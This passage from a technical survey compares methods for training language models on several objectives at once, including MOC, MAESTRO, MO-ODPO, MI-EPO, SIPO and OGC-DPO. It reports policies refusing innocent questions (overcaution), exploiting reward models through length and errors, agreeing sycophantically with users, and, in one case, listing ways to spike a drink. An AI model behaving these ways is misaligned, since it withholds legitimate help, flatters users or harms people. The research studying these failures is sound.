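GRPO keeps the clipped update but removes the critic. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version for several rewards, in which the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the code adds up each response's rewards. The advantage of a response is its total minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with totals of 5, 6, 6 and 7 have advantages of about −1.2, 0, 0 and 1.2, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. Removing the critic saves memory, but GRPO needs several samples per prompt, and normalising the total can hide differences between the separate rewards.

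Safe RLHF (2023) was an early method that replaced the fixed weights with a constraint. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then uses PPO to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit. A learned multiplier on the cost enforces the limit, much as MOPO's multipliers enforce its minimum levels. Each run produces a policy for one limit, so tracing the Pareto front still takes many runs.

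### From one policy per weight vector to a single policy

Rewarded Soups was an early way to avoid a separate training run for every weight vector. It trains one model per objective with PPO, then averages the models' parameters. With two objectives, only the models at the ends of the front have been trained with reinforcement learning, so the quality of the text that the blends between them produce is never evaluated during training. Bone Soups trains its models on mixtures of the rewards before merging them, but it still relies on merging for most of the front.

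Panacea trains the intermediate trade-offs directly. It uses low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's frozen ones, and inserts the weight vector into each adapter as scaling factors. During training it draws weight vectors at random, with extra emphasis on those that put all the weight on one objective.

A prompt-conditioned policy needs no change to the model's architecture. During training, the code draws each weight vector w from a distribution p. Write J_w(π) for the policy's average weighted reward when the prompt asks for w. Training maximises

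E_{w ~ p}[ J_w(π) ]

After training, the user or developer usually sets the weights. In *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small network chooses them for each prompt, though the method imitates its best responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

A policy trained on this objective may learn a good average answer and largely ignore the weights it is given. The result also depends on p, because a weight vector that rarely comes up in training contributes little to the average. Multi-Objective Control is designed to make the policy follow its weights, and MAESTRO changes which weights the policy trains on.

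### Multi-Objective Control: tying rewards to weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a term to the PPO objective that penalises a mismatch between the rewards a policy achieves and the weights in its prompt. Multi-Objective Control (MOC) maximises

c₁ · Σ w_m J_m(π) − c₂ · max( 0, d(w) − φ )

J_m is the PPO objective for reward m. The mismatch d(w) is the mean squared difference between the policy's average normalised rewards and the weight vector. The penalty applies only when d(w) exceeds a tolerance φ, set to 0.1.

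The normalisation maps an average reward to 1 and a reward two standard deviations below average to 0. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and both rewards are average. The normalised rewards exceed their weights by 0.2 and 0.8, so d(w) is (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34, which is above the tolerance. The penalty then pushes both rewards down, harmlessness four times as hard as helpfulness.

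The penalty's target is therefore never above the average reward. The penalty spreads out the policy's behaviour by holding down the score on the lower-weighted objective, while the first term improves the responses. This differs substantially from the weighted sum used by both MODPO and MORLHF. A user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 usually cares more about other objectives but doesn't want extra harm.

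The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and add up to one. As in MGDA, they should give the shortest mixture of the two terms' gradients, so that a step improves both terms where possible. Calculating separate gradients for billions of parameters would take a lot of computation, so He and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound that depends on the advantages, which PPO has already calculated. This gives a simple formula for the coefficients, and a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

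The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. These were the hypervolumes:

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| MORLHF | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The comparison with MORLHF slightly favours MOC, which had eleven weight vectors to MORLHF's five, because extra points can raise a hypervolume but never lower it. This could account for some of the modest gap on harmlessness and helpfulness, but probably not for the twofold gap on humour and helpfulness. MODPO scored a hypervolume of 3.7 in an additional test, but He and colleagues trained it only at equal weights, so the score is for a single model and can't be compared with that of a front.

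MOC and MORLHF both had a rank correlation of 1 between the weights and the balance of rewards on both pairs of objectives, meaning that the two moved in exactly the same order. MOC's advantage in control is that it gets this ordering from one model.

The method depends on the penalty. In a version trained on Qwen2.5-7B, removing the penalty lowered the rank correlation from 0.96 to 0.56 and the hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3, although the weights were still in the prompt. With the penalty alone, the correlation was about zero and the hypervolume was 1.9.

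To test generalisation, He and colleagues compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context on four random sets of weights that were absent from training. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolumes ranged from 13.3 to 15.6, while those of Rewards-in-Context ranged from 9.3 to 10.4. For humour and helpfulness, the ranges were 17.0 to 19.7 for MOC and 16.3 to 16.7 for Rewards-in-Context. MOC also kept the balance of rewards in the right order in all eight tests.

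However, its training weights ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so every new weight was within 0.05 of a training weight. That makes the test fairly easy, though the results do show that behaviour changes smoothly between neighbouring settings, which matters to anyone using a slider. Controlling three objectives was harder. MOC had almost twice the hypervolume of Rewards-in-Context, but its average rank correlation between each weight and the corresponding reward was only 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

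### MAESTRO: training on the weights that do worst

Lee and colleagues began with the problem of choosing p. They drew weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers non-negative numbers that sum to one and has one parameter α for each objective. For two objectives, (1, 1) makes all weight vectors equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits, and (0.5, 0.5) favours weights near 0 or 1. On HH-RLHF, (5, 5) gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, so a developer wouldn't know which to choose before training.

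Averaging can also hide poor performance at some weights. Suppose 90% of the sampled weights are easy and 10% are hard. A policy that scores 6 at the easy weights and 1 at the hard ones averages 5.5, while a policy that scores 5 and 2 averages 4.7. Training on the average therefore favors the first policy, although it scores half as much at the hard weights.

MAESTRO therefore trains the policy against an adversary that controls the Dirichlet distribution:

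max_θ min_α E_{w ~ Dir(α)}[ J_w(π_θ) ]

The adversary changes α to lower the average weighted reward, and the policy changes its parameters θ to raise it. Each iteration updates the adversary first.

1. Draw eight weight vectors from the current distribution, put them in eight prompts and let the policy respond.
2. Score the responses on each objective and convert each score into a smoothed rank within the batch, between 0 and 1. This stops a reward with large numbers from dominating. Let R_j be the weighted sum of the ranks for response j.
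3. For each objective i, calculate g_i, the average over the batch of (R_j − R̄)( log w_{j,i} − E[log w_i] ). R̄ is the batch's average R_j, and the expectation is taken over the current distribution.
4. Replace α_i with α_i · exp(−η g_i), where the step size η is 0.1 for two objectives, and keep the result between 0.001 and 100.
5. Draw new weights from the updated distribution and carry out a PPO step on 64 prompts.

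If responses with an unusually high weight on helpfulness score well, g is positive for helpfulness, so its α falls and such weights become rarer. Suppose instead that the distribution starts at (1, 1) and responses with equal weights score worst. The logarithm of each weight is then about −0.69, which is above its expected value of −1 under that distribution, so each of these low-scoring responses contributes negatively to g for both objectives. Both parameters rise, and the distribution becomes more concentrated around equal weights.

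This way of finding hard weights has a weakness. A low weighted reward doesn't necessarily mean the policy needs more training at those weights, because some weights have a lower maximum reward. With models A, B and C from the first table, the best available weighted sum is 9 when only helpfulness counts, 8 when only harmlessness counts and 6.5 at equal weights. An adversary would train more on equal weights even if the policy were already perfect everywhere. Lee and colleagues found the lowest weighted rewards near the middle, which they read as a sign that the objectives genuinely conflict. They also acknowledge that the update is a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the minimax objective.

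On HH-RLHF, the adversary gave MAESTRO a slightly better Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness, and a much better one for humour and helpfulness, than the same PPO method achieved with any of the three fixed distributions.

### How MAESTRO's fronts compare

All the methods in the main comparison used Llama-2-7B with low-rank adapters. Lee and colleagues trained them on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Reddit TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation dataset, and tested pairs of objectives at eleven weight vectors. In the plotted Pareto fronts for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, MAESTRO clearly beat Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. It also matched or beat MORLHF, which used eleven separate models and about ten times as much GPU time.

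They repeated the experiments on BeaverTails and Reddit TL;DR with five random seeds, though the tables of averages leave out MORLHF. These are the hypervolumes:

| Method | BeaverTails: harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails: humour and helpfulness | Reddit TL;DR: quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 8.9 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
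| Panacea | 7.7 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO's lead was larger at the worst weights, where the adversary is supposed to help. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, its lowest weighted reward across the eleven settings was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for Rewarded Soups.

On summarisation, MAESTRO and Bone Soups were effectively tied. The trade-off to learn was smaller because the quality and faithfulness scores were nearly unrelated. They agreed on which of two summaries was better 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, whereas the harmlessness and helpfulness scores agreed only 26% of the time. With a different reward model for quality, MAESTRO wrote almost the same summary regardless of the weights.

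Each MORLHF model is trained for a single weight vector, so with ideal training it should do at least as well there as a shared model that has to handle eleven. Where MAESTRO was ahead, the MORLHF runs had probably not reached their optimum. The result is good evidence that a single policy can replace a set of separately trained ones at an ordinary training budget, but well-tuned MORLHF may achieve better fronts than these.

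The training also generalised beyond the pair of objectives each policy was trained on. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse with a policy trained on humour and helpfulness. The rewards covered a range four to five times as wide as those from the model before reinforcement learning, given the same prompts.

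### Scoring the same responses with different reward models

To check whether the policies had learned to exploit errors in their reward models, Lee and colleagues rescored the responses each method had produced for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context collapsed, with a front well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

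That result is surprising, because reinforcement learning directly maximises the reward models' scores. One explanation is that Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce particular target scores, which ties it closely to the models that supplied them. MAESTRO's gains, by contrast, carried over to a second set of judges, but these were also reward models, and no people rated the responses. The test therefore rules out over-optimisation of one pair of scorers, but not exploitation of flaws that reward models share.

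It also exposed one such error. At high harmlessness weights, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model gave these refusals high scores, while the new one penalised them. Every method had the problem because they all used the same reward model. On-policy sampling brought the refusals into the training data, as its supporters would expect, but the reward model scored them highly. BeaverTails is a cleaner test because its prompts are meant to be harmful, so a refusal is usually appropriate.

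The main comparison doesn't include MODPO or online DPO. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Gupta and colleagues' multi-objective online DPO, but the Pareto fronts stayed collapsed, which they attribute to their smaller model and training setup. MAESTRO's results therefore show that it is among the best multi-objective reinforcement learning methods for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but not that reinforcement learning is better than training on preference pairs.

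### Newer models, and rewards that need no comparisons

Some of these methods did much worse when other researchers tried them on newer models. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, rebuilt MOC, Panacea and a plain prompt-conditioned policy with GRPO. They scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their own method, LambdaMix, has one low-rank adapter per objective. It mixes the adapters in proportion to the weights, lets the mixture write the responses, and updates it with rewards weighted the same way. The hypervolumes for three of the four models were:

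| Method | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MOC | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Panacea | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Prompt-conditioned policy | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Five separate GRPO models | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LambdaMix | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

MOC and Panacea barely improved on the untrained models, and MOC made two of them worse. GRPO replaced MOC's critic and training lasted only 500 updates, so this isn't a straightforward failure to replicate. Still, the large gains in the original MOC experiments may depend on the setup. MAESTRO wasn't tested.

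Putting the weights in the prompt gave decent responses but little control. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved the average helpfulness score by only 0.30 and harmlessness by 0.38, compared with 1.93 and 1.98 for LambdaMix. The prompt-conditioned policy seems to have learned one good compromise that varies little with the weights, which the averaged objective allows.

Karouzos and Aletras also tested the claim that a model needs feedback on what it writes at each weight vector. In one variant of LambdaMix, the reward weights varied, but an equal mixture of the adapters wrote every response. The range in helpfulness fell from 1.93 to 0.14. In another variant, the mixture varied while the reward weights stayed equal, and the range was just as narrow. Matching the responses to the weights clearly matters for this method. But the first variant also updated only the equal mixture, so the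 test doesn't separate the effect of fresh responses from that of training the other mixtures.

The second task used no human comparisons. The models solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K while obeying two extra instructions, such as writing at most 40 words or using no commas. One program checked the answer and another checked the instructions. With Qwen3.6-27B, raising the weight on correctness increased accuracy from 47% to 95% but reduced compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. All eleven settings were on LambdaMix's own Pareto front, and each increase in a weight improved the corresponding score.

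Unlike rewards learned from comparisons, rewards like these let sampling add information. The checker gives a true result for each new answer, so a policy that tries more answers can learn things that were not in any dataset.

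## The case for scoring fresh responses but keeping a simpler loss

Some researchers accept that a model should learn from its own responses but doubt that this requires reinforcement learning. They attribute the gains of online training to the fresh responses, and most of its instability and computing demands to policy-gradient methods. A developer could therefore sample and score responses during training, as MORLHF does, but update the policy with the DPO loss. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO did about as well as GRPO on Math500 and that both beat offline DPO, which fits this view for a single objective.

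The DPO loss needs only a pair of responses to the same prompt and a decision about which is better. An easy prompt raises both scores, so the comparison stays fair. PPO needs a critic to correct for how easy the prompt is.

### Multi-Objective Online DPO

Gupta and colleagues extended this idea to several objectives. Their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO), trains one prompt-conditioned policy in six steps.

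1. Draw weights. For each prompt, the code draws a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution and rounds the weights to one decimal place.
2. Write the weights in the prompt. A short instruction before the user's message lists each objective with its weight, such as helpfulness 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2.
3. Sample. The current policy writes two responses to the combined prompt.
4. Score. One reward model per objective scores both responses, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The reward models see the user's message but not the weights.
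5. Rank. The response with the higher weighted sum becomes y⁺ and the other becomes y⁻.
6. Update. The code applies the ordinary DPO loss to a batch of 128 pairs, with the starting model as the reference model.

Suppose the first response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. The weights then decide which one the policy should favour:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | First response | Second response | Preferred |
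|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | First |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.76 | Second |

The ranking flips when the weight on helpfulness is 0.625. In training, each pair is ranked only once, because each new weight vector comes with two new responses. But over many prompts, the policy learns to give responses like the first when the instruction puts a high weight on helpfulness, and like the second when it puts a high weight on harmlessness.

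A fixed dataset could provide the same training signal only if it had scores for both responses on both objectives. Here the reward models provide those scores for any response the policy generates, and each reward model can train on its own set of comparisons. MODPO's margins also make up for missing scores, but only for responses already in the dataset.

Ranking also discards information. Weighted sums of 0.70 and 0.69 produce the same label as 0.90 and 0.10, even though a difference of 0.01 may just be noise in the reward models. The derivation of DPO assumes that people sometimes choose the response with the lower reward, and the frequency of those choices determines how far the policy moves. MO-ODPO always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels lack this information. It therefore follows the KL-penalised objective less exactly than MODPO or MORLHF, regardless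 of its results in practice.

### What the first experiments found

Gupta and colleagues used XS and XXS, the two smallest versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. One task was HH-RLHF, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The other was Reddit TL;DR, with one reward for the quality of a summary and another for whether the original post supports it. The rewards conflict on both tasks. On TL;DR, comprehensive summaries score higher on quality, while short ones score higher on factual support because they contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

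They tested each method at 11 weight settings and gave all the methods roughly equal computation. For both model sizes and both tasks, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned policy trained with reinforcement learning. It did not dominate a version of Rewarded Soups whose single-objective models were trained with online DPO. Those models reached the highest scores on their own objectives, but each did badly on the objective it was not trained on, and blends of these models offered worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO.

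The comparison with the prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning policy is the most informative because that policy used the same weight instructions and also learned from its own scored responses, so the main difference was the loss. The policy trained with DPO had higher rewards and a wider range of behaviour, as we would expect if the simpler loss had no important disadvantage.

Those fronts were measured with the same rewards used in training, so Gupta and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline. They tested weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then the reverse. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than the baselines',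 with larger leads on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR. Its lead was smallest over the prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning policy, which suggests that training one policy across many weights accounts for part of the benefit.

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for harm, whichever loss trains the policy. When one user asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity, MO-ODPO with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness advised against it and listed the risks, while the reinforcement learning policy explained how to fake a CV. But when another user asked how to spike someone's drink, MO-ODPO at the same weight listed methods and then warned that this was dangerous and possibly criminal.

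### How far those results go

The reinforcement learning baselines used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO, with no clipping or critic. It makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds a baseline. Gupta and colleagues chose it because it is simple and has worked well on language tasks, but the experiments can't show that MO-ODPO would beat well-tuned PPO. They also provide little evidence about the compute PPO's critic requires or the instability it can cause. An epoch of MO-ODPO took slightly longer than an epoch of REINFORCE.

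Reward models often favour long responses, so in a further test Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 from the reward for every token. A response of the maximum length, 128 tokens, loses about 0.26 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. MO-ODPO stayed ahead, but the fronts moved much closer together, so part of its original lead came from writing longer responses. Each result also comes from a single run, so nobody can tell how much of a gap between two fronts is chance, and this matters most for small gaps like those left after the penalty.

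They also adjusted the rewards for KL divergence and again found MO-ODPO ahead. But the published formula adds the KL term instead of subtracting it, which would reward a policy for drifting from the reference model. This may be a typo, but it makes the test hard to rely on.

The weight distribution also needed tuning. Gupta and colleagues tried five values of the Dirichlet parameter and found that 1.0 worked best on HH-RLHF and 0.7 on TL;DR. Some other values made the policy collapse towards a few kinds of response. Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO's adversary to remove the need for this choice.

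### Making different weights produce different responses

In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) later tested MO-ODPO on open models. It beat their other baselines, but they noticed another fault when they plotted the rewards of individual responses at each weight setting. The average rewards moved in the right direction as the weights changed, but the points for different settings overlapped heavily. A response requested with a high weight on harmlessness often scored like one requested with a high weight on helpfulness.

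MI-EPO adds a term based on the mutual information between the response and the weights in the prompt, which measures how much one can learn about the weights from the response. If the policy produces the same response whatever the weights, the mutual information is zero.

For each prompt, the code draws two weight vectors. The policy writes its two responses, y¹ and y², using the first vector, w⁺. The second vector, w⁻, serves only as a contrast. For each response y, the extra loss is

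−log σ( β_w log( π(y|x, w⁺) / π_ref(y|x, w⁺) ) − β_w log( π(y|x, w⁻) / π_ref(y|x, w⁻) ) )

This has the form of the DPO loss, but it compares one response under two prompts instead of two responses under one prompt. The training code treats the first half of the formula as a constant, so an update can only make the response less probable under the wrong weights. Making it more probable under its own weights would reinforce whatever the policy had just written, good or bad. The term needs no reward. In the experiments β_w was 0.01, a tenth of the value in the DPO part of the loss, which kept the term's effect small.

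Xie and colleagues tested MI-EPO on safety with Alpaca-7B and on general assistance with Qwen3-8B. These were the hypervolumes:

| Method | Safety: helpfulness and harmlessness | Assistant: helpfulness and harmlessness | Assistant: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.98 | 5.84 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.19 | 0.68 | 1.82 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.13 | 0.46 | 2.00 |

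MI-EPO's hypervolume was about 75% larger than MO-ODPO's on the safety task, 18% larger on the assistant task with two objectives and 87% larger with three. The 87% figure exaggerates the improvement because a volume grows faster than an area as its sides lengthen. Making every side of a box 23% longer increases its volume by 87%, while making the sides of a square about 9% longer increases its area by 18%. The spread of rewards within a weight setting also fell, by about half on the safety task but only slightly on the assistant task.

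The MO-ODPO baseline in this comparison may differ from the published method. Xie and colleagues say that MI-EPO reduces to MO-ODPO when β_w is zero. But their loss ranks the two responses separately on each objective and adds up the weighted DPO losses, whereas Gupta and colleagues add up the weighted scores and rank the responses once. With equal weights, the two responses in the earlier example have weighted sums of 0.60 and 0.70, so MO-ODPO favours the second. The sum of losses favours neither, because each response is better on one objective and the sizes of the gaps don't count. If the baseline used this loss, the large gain on safety shows the value of the extra term, but MO-ODPO as published might have done better than 1.54.

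Responses also shouldn't always differ between weight settings. A question about the boiling point of water has the same best answer at every setting, but the extra term still pushes the policy to vary its answer. Only some of the overlap between the clouds of points is therefore a fault, since the objectives don't always conflict.

### Imitation first, then selection near the front

Other methods keep even more of the offline approach and sample new responses only between rounds of training. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a plain imitation loss. It starts with an offline stage that scores every response in the dataset with reward models and adds the scores to that response's prompt. The model then learns to reproduce all the responses, including the bad ones, so that it can associate each combination of scores with a kind of text.

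The dataset has few responses that score highly on several objectives, which is where a good front should lie. The online stage is meant to add more. The code sets the target for every objective but one to its maximum, sets the remaining target at random, and has the model generate 20,000 responses. The reward models score these, and the code keeps each response that reaches a threshold on at least one objective. With the threshold at the 70th percentile, that means scoring in the top 30% on at least one. For two unrelated objectives, about half of the responses would pass (1 − 0.7²), so the filter removes weak responses but doesn't keep only the best. The code then trains the model to imitate the remaining responses, mixed with original data that passed the same filter.

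Users express their preferences as weights, which the method converts into target scores. With two objectives, any weight of 0.5 or more becomes the maximum score. Smaller weights scale proportionally, so a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness becomes a target 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest score in the data. Yang and colleagues found that this gave better Pareto fronts than converting every weight in proportion, which would set mediocre targets for both objectives when the weights are equal.

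With Llama-2-7B, Rewards-in-Context had better fronts than MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on HH-RLHF and Reddit summarisation. The offline stage alone produced a respectable front, and the online rounds improved it. On summarisation, however, MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from a model that had become less faithful to the original posts as it learned to imitate the preferred summaries, while Rewards-in-Context started from the more faithful base model. Yang and colleagues themselves think this explains much of the advantage.

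In later comparisons, the method did less well. On TL;DR, Gupta and colleagues found that it reached a wide front early and then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO began with a narrow front at higher rewards and widened it with more training. The loss may explain this. Imitation can copy the model's best responses, but it can only use a bad response as an example of what to avoid by attaching a low score to it. DPO directly lowers the probability of the worse response. So fresh responses alone don't guarantee the gains of online training.

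### Writing a response that beats both

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses new responses to remove disagreements between objectives from the training data. In BeaverTails, the more helpful response is less harmless in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates responses on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the objectives disagree on 12% of pairs with three objectives and 18% with five.

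To test whether such pairs do harm, the researchers trained models on equal-sized samples in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The fronts of both MODPO and DPO soups got worse as the share rose, and at 90%, DPO soups barely improved on the untrained model. But models trained on fewer conflicting pairs also covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

Their method, SIPO, therefore tries to replace a conflict with something better:

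1. Train one DPO model per objective on the fixed dataset.
2. For each conflicting pair, combine the models' next-word predictions under several weight vectors and write a new response with each mixture.
3. Ask the combined models to criticise each new response from the standpoint of each objective, then to revise it.
4. Keep a revised response only if it appears to beat both of the original ones on every objective.
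5. Run DPO again, with the new response preferred to each of the originals.

The models from step 1 are also the judges in step 4, using the log-probability ratios that DPO treats as rewards. SIPO therefore uses no separate reward model or new human labels.

The filter in step 4 is strict. In the hunting example from the first section, the list of animals scored 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and the refusal scored 1 and 9. A replacement would have to be more helpful than the list and more harmless than the refusal. A list with advice about licences might score 7 and 6, and many users would prefer it to either response, but it would fail. When the objectives truly conflict on a prompt, there may be no response that passes.

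The results suggest that the judges accepted some responses they should have rejected. On HelpSteer, separate reward models scored the chosen responses higher than the originals on both objectives. But on BeaverTails, the chosen responses were much more harmless than the better original and about 12% less helpful. SIPO still produced clearly better fronts than MODPO, DPO soups and DPO loss weighting on both datasets. Removing the filter reduced performance more than removing the revision step did.

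Extra training alone probably doesn't explain SIPO's gain. SIPO involves more training than its baselines, but when Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on pairs without conflicts, it brought no improvement. They ran only one round of writing and retraining, and leave open whether the model could keep producing better responses in later rounds.

### Choosing which judgements to buy

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view of conflicts between objectives, treating them as a good reason to ask for a label. Its method, OGC-DPO, is for developers who can collect only a limited number of judgements and must choose which ones to request.

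In each of six rounds, the current policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The method can collect up to 300 labels per round, each for one pair on one objective, and it trains the policy on them with DPO before the next round. This resembles the fully online procedure in which people keep judging the model's latest responses, although reward models provided the labels in the experiments.

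OGC-DPO chooses labels by comparing two estimates. For each pair of responses, q is the probability that the first is preferred, as implied by the policy's log-probability ratios, and p_k is a small model's estimate of the probability that the label for objective k will favour that response. The expected DPO update is proportional to q − p_k. Suppose q is 0.5, and p_k is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.05, so the policy would probably learn more from the helpfulness label. OGC-DPO multiplies each gap by a measure of how much the update differs from those produced by earlier labels for the same objective. It then requests the label with the highest product and repeats the process.

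This rule tends to select conflicting pairs. If the guesses are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the policy can't match both, so at least one gap is 0.4 or more. Such pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate safety and helpfulness labels, and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

When Vu and colleagues prevented the method from requesting labels for conflicting pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. This is evidence against filtering out conflicts, but less direct evidence against SIPO, which generates replacements for the pairs it drops. Li and colleagues also used different training methods, which simply combine the objectives' losses or models. Vu and colleagues instead combined the gradients with RACO's clipped correction, which limits the damage when the gradients point in opposite directions.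 Conflicts may harm the first kind of training but help the second.

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations, ahead of random selection and two earlier selection methods. The lead was substantial for Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 10.72 against 9.37 for random selection. With the five objectives of HelpSteer, it was only 69.55 against 69.46, a gap smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds. All the methods chose from responses that their own policies had written, so the results compare ways to choose which responses to label and don't show whether fresh responses are better than old ones. Each run also gave the objectives equal weights and produced one model, so the experiments don't cover the rest of the Pareto front.

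### Offline DPO before online reinforcement learning

Developers of complete models often use both approaches, starting with offline DPO and then moving to reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains such sequences by what each stage gives the next. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write answers in a form that a program can grade, preference tuning moves it towards responses that people or a reward model rate highly, and reinforcement learning builds on both.

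*Limite 1B* (2026) reports a similar training order for a small model. The model learned from a larger model's outputs, went through one epoch of offline DPO, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and short supervised stages. Despite the offline start, the reinforcement learning eventually became unstable, which the developers attribute to high learning rates and training data that lagged well behind the policy. They averaged the model's parameters from before and after a supervised stage and continued training from the result.

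The online stage also doesn't necessarily fix faults introduced by the offline one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 7-billion-parameter version became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users during the DPO stage, and the sycophancy persisted through reinforcement learning. The preference data came largely from other models' responses. In one half, a simple rule determined the better response, and in the other, GPT-4.1 was the judge. Training on the GPT-4.1-judged half alone produced less sycophancy.

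A program that checks answers doesn't penalize flattery, so flattery can persist through on-policy sampling as long as the answers are right. Because the stages run in sequence, each also optimizes for its own goals, and the second doesn't weigh correctness against the preferences learned in the first. The result is one model with one trade-off instead of a Pareto front.

Some developers skip the offline preference stage. *What Broke & Why* notes that projects on reasoning and agents often go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning, because a program can check the result and there is no need to learn human preferences. Instruction tuning still matters. In one of the guide's examples, a model that had skipped it wrote malformed search queries, every attempt failed in the same way, and the reward never changed.

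## Whether a fixed dataset covers what the trained model will say

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO and MORLHF share an optimum. Their proof relies on an equation relating rewards to policies, which must hold for every response the model could write. The DPO and MODPO losses test that equation only on the responses in the dataset. If the trained model writes something else, a low loss doesn't show whether that response is good.

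Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) made this assumption explicit for a single objective in *The Importance of Online Data*. They note that the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning requires β log( π / π_ref ) to match the true reward for every prompt and response. Supervised learning can guarantee at most a small average error on responses like those in the training data.

### Three responses, two of them judged

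Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and β is 1. Annotators have compared A with B many times but have never compared C with either. They chose A over B in 78% of cases, so under the Bradley–Terry model A's reward is 1.25 higher than B's.

The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A to B, and it is lowest when the policy writes A 3.5 times as often as B. Both policies in this table do so:

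| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model | Reward for C that would make the policy optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Policy 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Policy 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 3.2 |

The two policies have the same DPO loss, but Policy 2 usually writes C, which nobody judged. In the last column, B's reward is set to 0 and A's to 1.25. Policy 2 is right only if C is much better than A, and the dataset contains no evidence about whether it is. MODPO has the same problem because its margin changes the best ratio of A to B but provides no information about C.

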